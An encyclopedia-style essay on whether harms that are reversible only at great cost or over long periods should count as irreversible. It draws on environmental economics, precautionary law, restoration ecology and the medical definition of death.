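# When harm that could be reversed is treated as irreversible because reversal costs too much or takes too long

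## What makes a harm reversible or irreversible

A harm is reversible if people, or nature left alone, can restore what it took away, and irreversible if nothing can. Lawmakers, economists, doctors and ethicists all use the distinction, mostly because a mistake that someone can correct later seems to call for less caution than one that nobody can. A broken window is at one extreme and an extinct species is at the other. Many harms fall in between because people could undo them in principle, but only at a cost nobody will pay or over a longer time than anyone will wait. Writers disagree about whether to count these harms as reversible or irreversible.

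A harm is *strictly irreversible* when no action, at any cost or over any time, would restore what was lost. It is *effectively irreversible* when reversal is possible in principle but so costly, slow or unlikely that people treat the harm as if nobody could undo it. Kahn and O'Neill, in *Ecological Interaction as a Source of Economic Irreversibility*, contrast extinction, which is physically irreversible, with mercury contamination in the mud of a lake bed. Dredging could remove the mercury, or the mud along with it, but would cost so much that they call the contamination "economically irreversible".

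### The puzzle about time

Taken literally, "irreversible" could apply to every change or to none. As Pols and Romijn (2017) explain in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, every change is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards, yet with enough time, energy and resources, somebody could in principle undo the effects of any change. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives small examples of the first sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the working time is gone forever, though nobody thinks this calls for special precautions. If a drilling project in Alaska starts five years late, the oil does not arrive when it otherwise would have.

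Some critics conclude that the notion of irreversibility is empty. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, answers this objection with a narrower conception. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, hold that a definition of irreversibility is useful only if it makes some changes, but not all, irreversible.

Much of the difficulty goes away if one separates events from states. When people talk of reversing a harm, they nearly always mean restoring the earlier state. A clean-up can't change the fact that a factory polluted a lake, but it can make the mud clean and the fish edible again. No repair, however good, gives back what people lose while they wait for it, such as the summers when a family's children could not swim in the lake.

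The mercury can be removed with enough money, so the question is when the expense makes reversal unrealistic. Pols and Romijn argue that this depends on who needs the reversal. For a community whose fertile soil is eroding fast, it makes no difference that the loss is physically reversible or brief by geological standards if the community cannot reverse it on a human timescale. On this view, reversibility is a matter of degree that depends on the capacities, values and resources of the people affected, and harms are rarely fully reversible or fully irreversible. Sunstein instead asks why people care about irreversibility. Either they want to keep a choice open until they know more (economists call the worth of doing so option value), or they fear losing something different in kind from anything that could replace it. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applied the same two ideas to public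 health and medicine but still concluded that the concept "remains poorly defined".

### Three senses of one word

Different fields use "irreversible" to mean different things. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. He asks what each sense applies to, and whether it is purely descriptive or also partly evaluative.

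The thermodynamic sense comes from nineteenth-century physics and has close ties to entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out and mixed. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, treat it as a neutral scientific concept, with no suggestion that anything has gone wrong. Practically every process on an everyday scale is irreversible in this sense. Mercury spreading through a lake is, and so is the burning of diesel in the dredger that comes to remove it. That makes the sense useless for sorting harms, and it is the one that people slide into when they say that everything is irreversible. (Even within science it may not be the whole story. *The many faces of irreversibility* (1989) defends a broader notion, which takes in radiation spreading out into space and the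 branching of natural evolution.)

In medicine, damage is irreversible when neither healing nor treatment will restore the lost health or function. This definition is purely descriptive if "health" names a biological fact, but not if it is partly a judgement about how a body ought to be, and philosophers of medicine disagree about which it is. Doctors also need to distinguish between senses of "reversible". In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that can later be switched off, while in the older alternative they destroy a small piece of brain tissue. In *No Going Back*, Pugh (2019) separates several senses in which such a treatment might be reversible, asks why each should matter morally, and concludes that stimulation is reversible in a sense that matters when comparing it with destroying tissue.

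The economic sense of "irreversible" is the one that most plainly depends on a value judgement. Somebody has to judge that the money for dredging would do more good elsewhere, because the chemistry of mercury doesn't determine what price is too high. That nobody will pay is a fact about behaviour, but it would change if the town on the shore became rich, and it is still a judgement to treat the harm as permanent because nobody will pay.

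Environmental scientists mix these senses. Buhr and colleagues examined 91 scientific articles, published between 1997 and 2023, in which reversibility or irreversibility plays a substantial part. They conclude that the word has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Some writers use "irreversible" to mean irreversible on a human timescale. Others mean a final end from which no return is technically possible, and Buhr and colleagues give extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution as examples. Kahn and O'Neill, however, count heavy pollution in a lake as reversible, since somebody could physically clean it. This difference may come from what each paper counts as a reversal rather than from any disagreement about chemistry or engineering.

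### Five questions inside "can it be undone?"

What a reversal has to achieve depends first on the *baseline*, the earlier state against which people judge restoration. The lake before the factory, before the first farms, or as it was last year? Kahn and O'Neill built a small model that shows how much can turn on the choice. Two kinds of fish compete in a lake that can support K fish in all. N₁ is the number of edible fish and N₂ the number of inedible ones, and they grow according to

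dN₁/dt = N₁ (1 − N₂ / (K − N₁))

dN₂/dt = N₂ (1 − N₁ / (K − N₂)).

Growth stops whenever N₁ + N₂ = K, whatever the mix of edible and inedible fish. Suppose K is 100, the lake starts with 50 of each, and anglers take 20 edible fish at once. Both populations then grow until the lake holds 100 fish again, but the inedible fish outnumber the edible ones when regrowth begins. Under the equations, the lake ends up with roughly 35 edible fish and 65 inedible ones. The total number of fish recovers completely without help, but the number of edible fish will never return to 50 unless someone intervenes.

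A harm can also be reversed only in part. Suppose dredging removes nearly all the mercury, so that people can swim again but still should not eat the fish every week. This is a *partial reversal*, and the harm that remains after the best available repair is the *residual loss*. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if something can be done but "it is not enough", and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. Whether a harm counts as reversed depends largely on what people will accept as the same thing back. Pols and Romijn give the example of someone who breaks your escargot tongs and buys you new ones. Hardly anyone would mind that the old tongs are still broken, but people may well mind if a contractor fills in their lake and digs another.

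The *reversal cost* is everything that must be given up to carry out the repair, no matter who bears the loss. This includes the dredging bill, the site that has to take the toxic mud, and the fishing that stops during the work. *Restoring natural resources with destination driven costs* (1998) deals with resources for which the cost depends mainly on the quality that the restorers aim for and much less on how bad things were when they started. In such cases, the best level of restoration can jump abruptly as the initial damage gets worse, and it may rise over some ranges of damage and fall over others. Restorers therefore have to decide what condition they want the lake in before anyone can say what reversing the harm would cost. The cost may also recur. In Kahn and O'Neill's model, a manager who wants 50 edible fish back within ten years of each harvest has to kill some of the inedible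 ones every year. Even killing almost all of them every year supports a harvest of only about 30 edible fish per decade.

*Recovery time* is the time from the harm until the earlier state, or an agreed equivalent, is restored. *Interim loss* is what people and nature lose during that time. Two lakes polluted with mercury may end up identical and cost the same to clean, but if one recovers in five years and the other in eighty, someone who was forty when the mercury went in will probably never fish in the second. Different professions can also be right about the same lake when they disagree on whether the harm is reversible, because they have different time spans in mind. Buhr and colleagues note that researchers may call a change reversible when it would reverse over centuries, while ecosystem managers think in years and decades.

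All of this assumes that the repair works. Often nobody knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells a 1997 example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying for reasons that scientists only partly understand. Adding iron acetate might help. Some experts think that the treatment will save the lake, some that the lake will repair itself anyway, and some that it will die whatever anyone does. In effect they disagree about whether the harm is reversible by treatment, reversible without it, or irreversible. The treatment would also do some damage to land animals that drink the water. Give the death of the lake a value of −12 and the damage to the animals −5, and the options look like this:

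| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake repairs itself | Lake dies regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The maximin rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which here is doing nothing (−12 against −17). The minimax regret rule instead compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Treatment could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so this rule favours treatment. Hansson defends the first rule as the truly precautionary one, while Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer the second because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. Neither rule uses probabilities. If the experts agreed that treatment had a 90 per cent chance of working, for example, most people would treat the lake, and would probably call the harm reversible too.

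### What follows from the label

The vagueness of "irreversible" matters outside philosophy because the word has legal consequences. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development, a state facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. The principle does not require states to prevent every such harm. On the plain wording, irreversible damage need not also be serious, so counting harms that are very expensive or very slow to reverse as irreversible brings more cases under the principle.

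In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to prepare a statement of the environmental effects of their proposals. Agencies must discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve (quoted in Sunstein 2008). The Act doesn't ban such commitments, but courts have insisted that agencies prepare the statement while it can still affect the decision. American law also uses irreversibility as a reason to exempt officials from a requirement. Those who spend federal money on cleaning up contaminated sites normally have to plan first, but Congress made an exception for cases where they must act to avoid an irreversible loss of natural resources.

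Calling a harm irreversible can also hurt what the label is meant to protect. If a government declares mercury pollution of the lake irreversible before it happens, that is a reason to stop the factory, but the same declaration afterwards is a reason not to pay for dredging. Buhr and colleagues warn that the classification can sway decisions about whether to intervene, and that claims of repairability can also be used strategically to excuse action or inaction. About three quarters of the articles they examined defined neither term.

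There are four main proposals for how to describe harms like the mercury in the lake. One is to call a harm irreversible once the cost, delay or improbability of reversing it passes some threshold, even though someone could in principle undo it. A second is to keep the word for harms that no action could ever undo, so the mercury would count as reversible but expensive to remove. A third is to drop the category and measure how reversible each harm is. The fourth is to divide every harm into the part that repair can restore and the loss that remains.

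## The case for counting very costly or slow reversal as irreversible

The idea that a harm can count as irreversible even though somebody could undo it goes back at least to two economics papers from 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined what planners should do when they are unsure how much environmental damage a project will cause. They defined an irreversible act as one that would be infinitely costly to reverse, then extended their concern to acts that would merely be very costly to reverse. Their example was the clear-cutting of a redwood forest. Redwoods can grow back on the same land, but too slowly to matter to anyone deciding whether to log.

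In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) had already used clear-cutting a redwood forest and building a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon as examples of losing a whole environment, and had distinguished such losses from pollution.

The other 1974 paper, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, concerned a ring road around Paris that planners could build only by destroying public forests. Henry counted a decision as irreversible if it greatly narrows later choices "for a long time", so building the road would qualify even if later generations could tear it up and replant the trees. His definition depends on what people can still choose in the meantime and Arrow and Fisher's on the cost of going back, but neither requires the loss to be permanent. Both papers concluded that standard cost-benefit calculations are biased toward such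 projects because they leave out the value of keeping a choice open.

The wide definition became the usual one among later economists. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr cite Henry and call a decision irreversible when it is "very costly to reverse", without mentioning infinite cost. One of their examples is the build-up of greenhouse gases, which do eventually leave the atmosphere. The paper uses an average atmospheric lifetime of 500 years for carbon dioxide.

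### Why economists widened the word

Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls that other economists in the 1970s responded to the idea of irreversibility by saying that either everything is irreversible or nothing is. Some added that even the loss of a canyon is "economically" reversible if people can find something else to enjoy in its place. Perhaps the most common view in the profession was that irreversibility was an "empty box".

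To answer the critics, Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, compared two mistakes by a manufacturer. A manufacturer who produces too much this month will have unsold stock but can produce less next month, while one who builds too large a factory can't recover the money quickly. They treat a decision as reversible if its consequences "can be readily altered with negligible losses", so they count the oversized factory as an irreversible commitment, even though its owner could knock it down. This test for reversibility is much stricter than asking whether reversal would be very costly. Many harms are neither cheap to undo nor ruinously expensive, and the comparison doesn't settle which of them should count as irreversible.

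Fisher and Krutilla took their standard for natural areas from the economist Burton Weisbrod's 1964 work. Under this standard, planners should count the value of keeping the option to preserve an area if restoring its original state would take too many resources or too much time, even if restoration is technically possible.

Fisher and Krutilla counted very slow reversal as irreversible, just as they did very costly reversal, and old forests show why. An old forest forms over centuries as one community of plants replaces another, and after clear-cutting the sequence has to start again. In the tropics, they thought, several generations might be enough for a forest to grow back that looks roughly like the original to an undemanding visitor, though probably without the same animals living together in the same way. In deserts, high mountains and the Arctic, recovery would take centuries if it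 happened at all.

Slow recovery can also fail. Fisher mentions work by Albers and Goldbach on cleared forests where hardy grasses take over ground that the original trees would have reclaimed, so the same forest may not return even after centuries. Kahn and O'Neill describe the same thing in overgrazed grasslands, where desert scrub moves in and keeps crowding out the grass after herders take the cattle away. An estimate that a forest will need 400 years to recover is therefore partly a guess that nothing will interrupt the recovery for that long. The longer the estimate, the less safe it is to assume the harm will eventually be reversed.

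### The argument in three steps

Put as generally as possible, the argument for the wide definition runs as follows.

1. A decision about a possible harm should respond to what will happen if the harm occurs.
2. If nobody will reverse the harm, the people it affects bear the same loss as they would if reversal were impossible.
3. So the bare possibility of reversal should earn the act no credit, and whoever is deciding should treat the harm as irreversible.

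Suppose two lakes have mercury in their mud. No known method could remove it from the first. Dredging would clean the second, but it would cost more than the region will ever pay. Families at both lakes give up swimming and eating the fish for the same number of years. A regulator who worries less about the second lake because its pollution is "reversible" is giving weight to dredging that will never happen. Tim Lenton, a climate scientist known for work on tipping points, has made the general point that something reversible in principle may not be reversible in practice.

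Sunstein reasons in the same way about climate change. Because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, he says climate change threatens to be irreversible "at least for all practical purposes", and he warns that without early precautions the results may be irreversible "or at best difficult and expensive to reverse". He distinguishes the two possibilities but gives the same advice for both, which is to take precautions now so that later generations have room to adjust.

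Pols and Romijn include the practical test in their definition. They propose that a change is irreversible for a particular party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party cannot undo them or acquire the means to, and the change destroys something that the party has reason to think irreplaceable (or creates something that has no equivalent). They apply this to Tanzania, where the government has leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The change may well be reversible for the country, since the leases run out, but it is irreversible for the smallholders who farmed that land.

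The strongest of the other reasons for counting slow reversal as irreversible is that people suffer while they wait. Fisher and Krutilla's two main concerns about restoration are how long people must put up with the damage and whether the restored place is authentic. The damage may also get worse during the delay. When builders strip the plant cover from Arctic ground, the bare soil absorbs more of the sun's heat, the frozen ground thaws, and the land erodes into gullies. These deepen over the years, so postponing the repair makes it a bigger job.

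The prospect of repair may also make people careless. Kahn and O'Neill discuss "pulse fishing", in which boats fish one species extremely hard for several seasons, then leave it to recover while they fish another. This looks efficient in population models where each species recovers independently of its competitors. People take more fish because they expect the stock to recover, but if a competitor fills the gap, as the inedible fish did in Kahn and O'Neill's model lake, the damage lasts. This single example doesn't show how often the prospect of repair has this effect.

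A cost-benefit study can count a future clean-up in a factory's favour even if nobody has set aside the money for it. The profits come early, and the bill goes to whoever holds office when the mercury is found, who will have other things to spend money on. How often this happens depends on particular laws and budgets, but the incentive to leave the clean-up unfunded is clear. Fisher and Krutilla were similarly doubtful about giving wilderness areas to industry "on the supposition that they can be restored eventually", partly because the restored areas might satisfy only the least demanding visitors.

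### How much credit a possible repair deserves

The claim that an unrepaired harm is as bad as an irreparable one holds for the people who live through it, but it is less secure for everyone else. If the redwoods do return in 600 years, people alive then will have a forest that they would not have had if loggers had wiped out the species. A forecast that a harm will go unrepaired is also more likely to be wrong when repair is possible but too expensive. The region around the second lake might become rich, or an engineer might find a cheap way to bind mercury in mud, whereas the first lake would need a method that nobody can yet describe. Fisher and Krutilla accept that growing knowledge may well shorten restoration for ordinary landscapes, especially in damp climates where plants grow back fast, but they resist the idea for extraordinary ones. Giving "no credit" for the possibility of repair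 is therefore too strong, because that possibility is worth something even when nobody expects the repair to happen.

Treating repairable harm as irreversible overstates the expected harm, by an amount that depends on how likely repair is. Suppose pollution would cost a lakeside town $1 million a year for 50 years, or $50 million in all if later losses count as much as early ones. Dredging after ten years would cost $15 million, so the total harm with repair would be $25 million, including the $10 million already lost. If the chance of dredging is 10 per cent, the expected harm is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 25 = $47.5 million. A regulator who treats the pollution as irreversible will use $50 million and overstate the harm by about 5 per cent, which is probably less than the error in the other figures. If the chance of dredging is 60 per cent, the expected harm is $35 million and the overstatement is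 43 per cent.

So calling such harm irreversible is an approximation, and a good one when repair is very unlikely. Defenders of the label can say that regulators need simple categories and that people who want a project approved tend to be optimistic about repairing the damage. Both are reasonable arguments for using the label when the chance of repair is below some threshold, but not for using it whenever repair is uncertain.

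The wide definition may also cover more than its supporters want, because many measures to prevent harm are themselves very costly to undo. Saphores and Carr give the example of replacing coal-fired power stations with gas-fired ones to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If warming turns out to be mild, the owners can't recover most of the money they spent. Under the wide definition, emitting carbon dioxide and building the plants that avoid it are both irreversible, so a government can't use the label alone to decide which mistake is worse. In Saphores and Carr's model, when uncertainty about the future stock of pollution is small, there is no simple rule in favour of early action. When the uncertainty is large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately. Fisher and Urvashi Narain found that costs investors can't recover are a reason to invest less in cutting emissions at first, if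 the risk of a catastrophe doesn't depend on emissions. If emissions raise that risk, the effect can go in either direction.

Supporters of the wide definition can accept all this, because they never meant the label as a ban. Fisher writes that an irreversible decision may still be right, and that irreversibility changes the balance of costs and benefits without removing the need to weigh them. A permanent loss may also matter little. Fisher grants that burning a coal deposit to generate electricity is irreversible in the strictest sense, but other deposits and fuels can replace it, whereas people who care about the Grand Canyon would have no substitute if it were flooded. Irreversibility also makes little difference if nobody will ever want to go back. Fisher and Krutilla point out that it poses no special problem when a natural area is losing value relative to the gains from developing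 it. They expected unique places in industrial countries to gain value by that comparison.

### When leaving a harm in place is a choice

The weakest part of the argument is the forecast that reversal will not happen, and how weak it is depends on what would reverse the harm. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post, separates effects that would fade on their own once people stop causing them from effects that people could reverse if they tried. The redwoods belong to the first group and the mercury to the second.

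Forecasts about nature don't depend on anyone's willingness to pay for repair, but they can still go badly wrong. Fisher gives an example from climate economics. DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus, treated the removal of carbon dioxide from the air as a single, unchanging process. It implied that the concentration would return to its level at the time within a few hundred years and to its pre-industrial level within a thousand. But while the air exchanges carbon fairly quickly with the surface of the ocean, the surface mixes with the deep ocean much more slowly. According to one calculation that Fisher cites, the concentration after a thousand years would still be well over twice its level at the time. Nordhaus later replaced the single equation with three, but for years the model had assumed a natural recovery far faster than the real one.

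A forecast that nobody will dredge the lake is different, because it predicts what governments, companies and voters will choose. This raises a serious objection to the wide definition. If a harm is irreversible whenever nobody will pay to undo it, a government can make a harm irreversible by refusing to pay, and a society less willing to spend money on repair will have more irreversible harms than another with identical lakes. The forecast may also help make itself true, because calling a harm irreversible can influence decisions about whether to intervene, as Buhr and colleagues warn.

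Moral philosophers have long disagreed about a closely related problem. Suppose a factory owner can build and clean up any mercury that spills, build and leave the mercury, or not build at all. Building and cleaning up would be best for everyone, and building without cleaning up would be worst. The owner could afford to clean up but won't. Should the owner build? Possibilists say yes, because the owner's best option includes building. Actualists say no, because if the owner builds, the worst outcome will follow. The argument for the wide definition relies on the actualists' reasoning, so it faces the standard objection that people shouldn't be able to escape a duty by predicting that they will fail to do it.

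The complaint is much weaker when one party causes the harm and another would have to repair it. A town council that approves a factory this year can't make the council of 2070 pay for dredging. It has to predict what that council will do, much as it has to predict how fast the mercury will spread. A possibilist can agree, since the later council's decisions are not among the present council's options. Many slow or expensive repairs would fall to someone else in this way because they would take place long after the decision that made them necessary.

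Where the same party does control both, supporters of the wide definition can reply better by making the forecast conditional on a stated policy than by insisting on it. For example, the council's advisers might report that nobody will dredge the lake before 2080 if the law stays as it is and nobody sets money aside. They might add that a contractor will clean up any spill within ten years if the company pays the full cost of dredging into a fund before the factory opens. Both statements can be true. The pollution is effectively irreversible under the first policy and reversible under the second, and the council can see that it could demand the fund.

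Stating the condition also takes away the excuse, because a minister who calls the mercury irreversible "under present policy" invites the question of why the policy should stay as it is. The reply works only if people keep the condition when they repeat the claim, since calling the mercury irreversible without it doesn't invite that question.

Fisher and Krutilla compare two uses of Yellowstone National Park. The United States has protected the park by law, and a later legislature could repeal that law and use the underground heat to generate electricity. If power companies had tapped the heat first, the geysers would eventually have stopped, and no law could have restarted them. Fisher and Krutilla use this example to show that preservation leaves both choices open. But the power of repeal also makes promises of repair less reliable, because a legislature that can open a park to power companies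 can also cancel the programme meant to restore it. Money that a company has already paid into an independent fund is therefore a much better basis for predicting a repair than a government's announcement that it intends to do the repair.

Pols and Romijn make a similar argument about laws that harm a minority, using anti-gay legislation as their example. The people harmed by such a law cannot repeal it, though the government that passed it could. Pols and Romijn argue that if the law has no expiry date, policy-makers should evaluate it as they would any permanent change. This seems right for the people affected, or for a foreign charity deciding whether to help them leave the country, because they have to predict what the government will do. But the government can choose to repeal the law, so it should compare what will happen if it does with what will happen if it doesn't. Likewise, a ministry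 that could pay for dredging should compare the results of dredging and not dredging when it considers whether the lake is beyond repair.

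## The case for reserving "irreversible" for harm that cannot be undone

On the strict view, "irreversible" applies only to losses that no amount of money could undo, such as the extinction of a species. The mercury in the lake doesn't qualify, because dredging would remove it if someone paid for the work.

Harm that cannot be undone calls for different evidence and different responses than harm that costs too much or takes too long to undo, which is one reason to keep the two apart. Chemists and engineers can say whether any treatment would remove the mercury, but whether the region will pay for it depends on voters, who can change their minds. In *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept*, Murcia, Aronson and colleagues (2014) insist on this distinction for damaged ecosystems. They argue that the obstacle to restoration is often its cost and a lack of political will to pay it, and that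 talk of ecological points of no return often hides this. They accept that a society may decide not to restore a place, but they object to presenting that decision as a finding that restoration is impossible.

Even economists who use "irreversible" broadly treat extinction as a special case. Fisher and Krutilla ask both whether people can reverse a loss and whether they can ameliorate it, meaning soften its consequences in some other way. They describe the wholesale loss of species as "impossible to reverse and difficult to ameliorate". The mercury contamination, by contrast, is reversible at a price, and the region could ameliorate some of the harm by buying fish elsewhere and building a swimming pool.

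Supporters of the strict view also worry that the word will lose its force. Buhr and colleagues point out that phrases like "irreversible losses" can serve mainly as warnings of serious risk, and the definitions they collected show signs that the word has weakened. Lenton, for example, calls a change irreversible if the system fails to recover when the pressure on it falls back below the tipping point, even if a larger fall would bring it back. Scientists who need a stronger sense have to add an adverb. One paper separates "irreversible" from "permanently irreversible" change, and another separates "truly irreversible" transitions from grassland to woodland from those that merely take a bigger push to undo. These examples show how writers use the word. It is plausible that readers have also stopped heeding it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

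How broadly "irreversible" is defined also affects how firm a rule can be. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III proposed that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way they couldn't reverse if they later wished to. If this rule covers only harm that cannot be undone, it forbids fairly few acts, and a government might treat it as close to absolute. If it also covers harm that would be too expensive or slow to undo, it forbids a great many mines, dams and motorways, and governments would soon treat it as one consideration among many. Species might then get less protection than under the narrow rule.

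### When technology improves

The cost of repair can fall after officials have judged a place beyond repair. In south-western Australia, the mining company Alcoa clears about 600 hectares of jarrah (a kind of eucalyptus) forest every year. At first it replanted the mined land with pines and other non-native trees, just to hold the soil. Murcia and colleagues report that after decades of research the company can bring back almost all of the native plant community. An inspector in the early years might reasonably have called the loss of that community irreversible. Murcia and colleagues also cite an analysis of 621 restored and created wetlands, in which projects after 1995 came closer to undisturbed wetlands than earlier projects did. They are arguing for restoration and picked encouraging examples, but a few successes are enough to show that a judgment of irreversibility can become outdated.

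Extinction is the standard example of strict irreversibility, but Buhr and colleagues mention "de-extinction" technologies, whose promoters claim that they can overcome it. Suppose geneticists edited the DNA of a living pigeon until its eggs hatched into something very like the passenger pigeon, which died out in 1914. Would that have reversed the extinction?

A defender of the strict view could say no, because these are new birds that resemble the old ones and have no passenger pigeons to learn from. But by that standard the replanted jarrah forest is also just a new forest that resembles the old one, and hardly any ecological damage would count as reversible. The defender could instead say that the pigeons are back, so their extinction was never strictly irreversible and people in 1914 merely lacked the means to undo it. This seems the better answer if the birds are close enough to the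 originals, but it makes every claim of strict irreversibility a forecast about technology. The defender can avoid making that forecast by saying "irreversible by any known means". A loss that nobody knows how to repair at any price is still very different from one that people know how to repair at a cost they can estimate.

### The same word before and after the damage

The most practical objection to the wide definition is that it leads to bad decisions after the damage is done, even though it leads to good ones beforehand. In the lakeside town, the pollution would cost $50 million in all, or $25 million if the lake were dredged after ten years. Suppose the factory would bring the town $30 million. The council's advisers are confident that nobody will ever dredge, so they call the harm irreversible and recommend against building. If they had expected dredging, they would have recommended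 the factory.

The council builds it anyway. Ten years later, dredging would cost $15 million and prevent $40 million of future losses. A councillor who reads in the old report that the damage is irreversible will turn down a net gain of $25 million. The council used the forecast that nobody would dredge to decide whether to build, but it can't use that forecast to decide whether to dredge.

A company that wants a permit will say that any damage can be repaired, but once it faces a bill for the repair, it has a financial motive to call the damage irreversible. A strict definition would stop it from calling mercury pollution irreversible to avoid dredging. But the same definition makes it easier to play down the damage when seeking the permit, because the company can truthfully tell the council that the pollution will be reversible.

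Harm wrongly labelled irreversible can later become irreversible. Bestelmeyer's *Threshold Concepts and Their Use in Rangeland Management and Restoration* describes how this can happen on grazing land in the United States. Grazing and drought leave too little grass to carry the fires that would kill shrubs, so the shrubs crowd out the grass, as in the overgrazed grasslands that Kahn and O'Neill describe. Removing the shrubs and reducing the grazing could still bring the grassland back at this stage. If nobody does so, soil washes and blows away from the bare ground between the shrubs, and eventually too little good soil remains for grass seed to establish.

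Managers responsible for tens of thousands of hectares tend to classify land by something easy to measure, such as shrub cover. They label land with too many shrubs "past the threshold", which implies that restoring it would cost too much. Some of that land might have recovered with just a change in how many cattle ranchers kept on it. But managers leave it alone, the soil keeps eroding, and the result is what Bestelmeyer calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy of irreversible change". Bestelmeyer also sees benefits in such categories, because they direct limited money to land where cheap measures are most likely to work. The harm comes from sorting land by a measure that doesn't show whether the land can recover.

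### The dispute over "novel ecosystems"

Ecologists have debated this question using the term "novel ecosystem". *Novel ecosystems* (Hobbs, Arico and colleagues, 2006) drew restoration ecologists' attention to places where human activity has produced combinations of species with no historical precedent. *Towards a Conceptual Framework for Novel Ecosystems* (Hallett, Standish and colleagues, 2013) calls an ecosystem "hybrid" if it has changed but could return to its historical state, and "novel" if it has crossed a threshold and cannot return. On this view, managers should stop trying to restore a novel ecosystem and ask what it can offer as it is, such as habitat for a rare bird.

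How much harm counts as irreversible depends on what "cannot" means, and Hallett and colleagues use the word broadly. They say that people could often reverse a threshold in theory but lack the knowledge, money or public support to do it in practice. For instance, residents near woodland may not tolerate the fires that would restore it. Another of their cases is a small remnant of forest on Santa Cruz in the Galapagos. It still has its native trees and shrubs, but an invasive plant covers more than half the ground and stops native herbs from establishing. Herbicide might do more damage than the plant and let in other invaders, so they class the forest as novel. They do this even though they call it relatively pristine and nobody has measured the threshold there.

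Hobbs, Higgs and colleagues (2014) go further in *Managing the whole landscape*, saying that just about anything may be reversible with enough resources and effort, apart from stark physical changes such as wetlands turning salty. They mention abandoned farmland in the Florida Everglades that was deeply ploughed, heavily fertilised and full of invasive plants, where restorers removed the soil. But they say that in many places financial, technical, social and institutional limits make changes "practically irreversible", at least under prevailing political and economic conditions.

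Murcia and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated an ecological threshold that would prevent restoration, and that the novel label could become a "license to trash" for companies that want to avoid paying for it. Ensia's *Novel ecosystems are a Trojan horse for conservation* (2015), an opinion piece by Daniel Simberloff, Murcia and Aronson, gives an example from Colombia. A sugarcane grower who had illegally cleared forest up to the edge of rivers defended the clearing by saying that scientists now recommended seeking a new ecosystem that provides a service over restoring the old one. According to the piece, other landowners then boycotted a government project to restore forest along the Cauca River. This is one incident, told by opponents of the concept, and the landowners may have had other reasons for not wanting trees. But it shows how people who are still damaging land can use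 an argument meant for places already damaged.

Bestelmeyer (2015), in *Thresholds, Novel Ecosystems, and the Sanctity of History*, sees no evidence that even intensive efforts can bring back the historical state where soil has been lost or invasive plants have spread through a landscape. In parts of the New Mexico desert, attempts to restore the once-dominant black grama grass have failed.

Murcia and colleagues want proof that restoration is impossible, while Bestelmeyer wants proof that it works. Past failures don't prove that restoration is impossible, but nobody could ever prove that all future efforts would fail, so by Murcia and colleagues' standard almost no ecological change short of extinction would count as irreversible. Anyone who holds this strict view has to accept that consequence, and also that the melting of an ice sheet is reversible, since ice sheets can regrow over geological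 time. Buhr and colleagues object that stressing such slow reversals, when the melting also causes extinctions, in effect treats the lost species as dispensable.

Bestelmeyer also argues that admitting the limits of restoration need not weaken conservation. People who know they can't fully restore a grassland have more reason to protect the ones that are left. And a manager who accepts a damaged place as a novel ecosystem has decided to keep looking after it, whereas land seen as merely degraded may end up as cropland or a building site.

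The phrase "too costly to reverse", which Buhr and colleagues take from earlier ecological work, avoids some of this trouble because it identifies the obstacle. They say that "irreversibility" in this usage may stand for a deliberate judgement by the people involved. They also warn against treating the likely irreversibility of global changes as a reason to give up on local and regional restoration, where at least partial repair is possible.

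### "Irreversible" and "permanent" in the definition of death

Medicine has a better-developed vocabulary for this problem because doctors had to decide when they could take organs from a patient. *Presumed consent for organ preservation in uncontrolled donation after cardiac death* quotes the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law for the American states, under which a person is dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain. The article also describes the "dead donor rule", which allows surgeons to take organs only from the dead and forbids killing a patient for organs.

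In one common form of organ donation, doctors withdraw treatment that is no longer helping, the patient's heart stops, and the doctors wait a few minutes before declaring death. Resuscitation might sometimes still restart the heart then, so it is unclear whether its function has ceased irreversibly.

*The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* explains how the neurologist James Bernat distinguished "irreversible" from "permanent". A function is lost *irreversibly* if no known technology could restore it. It is lost *permanently* if it will not return by itself and nobody will try to restart it. Every irreversible loss is therefore permanent, but a permanent loss may be reversible for a while. Bernat argues that doctors ordinarily declare death once the loss is permanent. They don't try to resuscitate a patient who has refused it just to confirm that resuscitation would fail. The Institute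 of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, defended organ donation by saying that people commonly understand "irreversible" to mean "permanent".

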